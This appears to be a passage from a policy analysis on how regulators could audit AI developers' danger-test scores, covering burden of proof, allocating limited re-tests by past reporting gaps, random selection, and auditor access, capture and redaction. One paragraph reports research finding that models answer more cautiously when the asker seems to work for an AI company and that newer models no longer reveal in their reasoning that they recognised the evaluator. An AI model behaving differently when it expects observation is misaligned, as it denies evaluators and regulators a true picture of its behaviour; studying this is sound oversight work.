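**Placing the burden of proof on the developer** means treating the model as over the trigger until the developer shows otherwise. The regulator doesn't have to estimate how much the developer inflates its reports, so it avoids most of the statistical problems. Bank supervisors do something similar when a bank's forecasts fail badly enough to reach the red zone. But nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible test, so the regulator would have to say beforehand what evidence is enough, such as a score below 55 from an approved tester. If every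 approved tester were busy for six months, the rule would in effect ban the model for that time.

The EU's rules put much of this burden on the Commission instead, because it must substantiate a concern through its own evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a risk. The British committee lists the absence of proof of safety before release as one of its ten gaps. Closing that gap would place the burden on every developer, whatever its record, so the record would affect only how much proof the regulator demanded.

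**Changing the result** needs the most data and would require a new legal power. It adds little to a decision about one model, since a margin can produce the same outcome. It would be more useful for comparing models from different developers, such as when a government department is choosing which to buy, because a margin leaves the misleading scores unchanged.

### Sharing out a fixed number of re-tests

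Suppose six developers each publish 20 danger-test scores a year, and a regulator can re-test only 24 of the 120. Outsiders have already checked four earlier scores from each developer. The table shows three ways to divide the re-tests. Every reported score is 48, to keep the arithmetic simple. The last row gives the estimated number of re-tests that would find a true score of 55 or more, based on the earlier figures for shrinkage.

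| Developer | Average past gap | Equal shares | By past gap | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Found over the trigger | | 7.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Dividing the re-tests according to past gap finds about two more dangerous results than dividing them equally. A regulator that cared only about this year's total would go further and re-test all 20 of A's scores and four of B's, which would find 11.5 dangerous results.

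This would leave F unchecked, even though its good record rests on four old results and a developer's habits change. If F's lean typically shifts by 5 points from one model to the next, it will typically have moved 10 points after four models. F would also know that nobody was checking, so it would have less reason to keep its tests thorough.

In the last column, the regulator shares 12 re-tests equally and divides the other 12 in proportion to past gaps. It finds about one fewer dangerous result than it would by following past gaps alone, but it keeps every record current. With four checked reports, shrinkage gives a developer's own record half the weight, which puts A's likely lean at 7 points, B's at 5 and F's at 2. Dividing all 24 re-tests in proportion to those estimates gives the same allocation, so the split also has a statistical justification. With longer records, the regulator could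 divide more than half of the re-tests by past gap.

Once the regulator has decided how many of a developer's scores to re-test, it should choose all, or at least some, of them at random. If auditors re-tested only scores just under the trigger, near 55, a developer with something to hide would do better to report 30 than 48. Those scores are the most tempting to re-test because re-testing a reported 20 would hardly ever change a decision.

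Unequal shares of the re-tests can also distort the industry average. If this year's gaps matched the past ones, a simple average of all 24 re-tests in the last column would be 5.3 points, because developer A accounts for seven of them. The regulator should average each developer's gaps first and then average the six results, which gives the correct figure of 4 points.

If A's gap fell from 10 to 7, that would not show that the regulator's extra audits had worked. A's past gap of 10 is probably partly bad luck, and shrinkage predicts that its next gaps will average about 7 even if A changes nothing.

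### The limits of re-testing

Re-testing often comes too late to affect a release. A developer that follows the EU's code can deliver its Model Report on the day the model goes on sale, so any test prompted by that report begins after the release. Choosing the testers also takes time, although the Commission can keep a list of approved experts or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Until the new result arrives, officials have only the developer's report, its record and any margin they have set.

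Good auditors are also scarce and expensive. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs the same range of experts as the team that built the model. Krywko quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as saying that even a million documents are useless to auditors without "access to people, primarily". Audits on that scale could cover only a few companies. Repeating one danger test is a much smaller job, though the testers would still need to ask the engineers how they set up the original.

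Where access is voluntary, a developer can withhold it. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators as much access inside the company as its own risk teams have.

Working inside a company could make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks will come to see the employees as friends, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei's proposal would let evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial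 and political interests to influence redactions anyway. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published. To measure how much a developer inflates its self-assessments, a regulator would need at least the evaluator's score and a description of the test to be left unredacted.

The EU's rules are stricter than the American accord, because the Commission appoints the experts and considers their contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. But the organisations with the most experience of testing the best models often gained it by working with developers. If the Commission rejected them all, it might have to rely on testers who are more independent but less able to bring out what a model can do.

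Even an independent and skilled tester may not see how a model normally behaves. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but an evaluator using a company account might get safer answers than a stranger would. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use can't show a new problem before it happens.

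AI companies may also fail to act on what outside evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the company had published no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard that it linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower.

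Governments did little more. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. A record would let a regulator count some of the neglected findings later, when it decided which developers to audit or how wide a margin to require.
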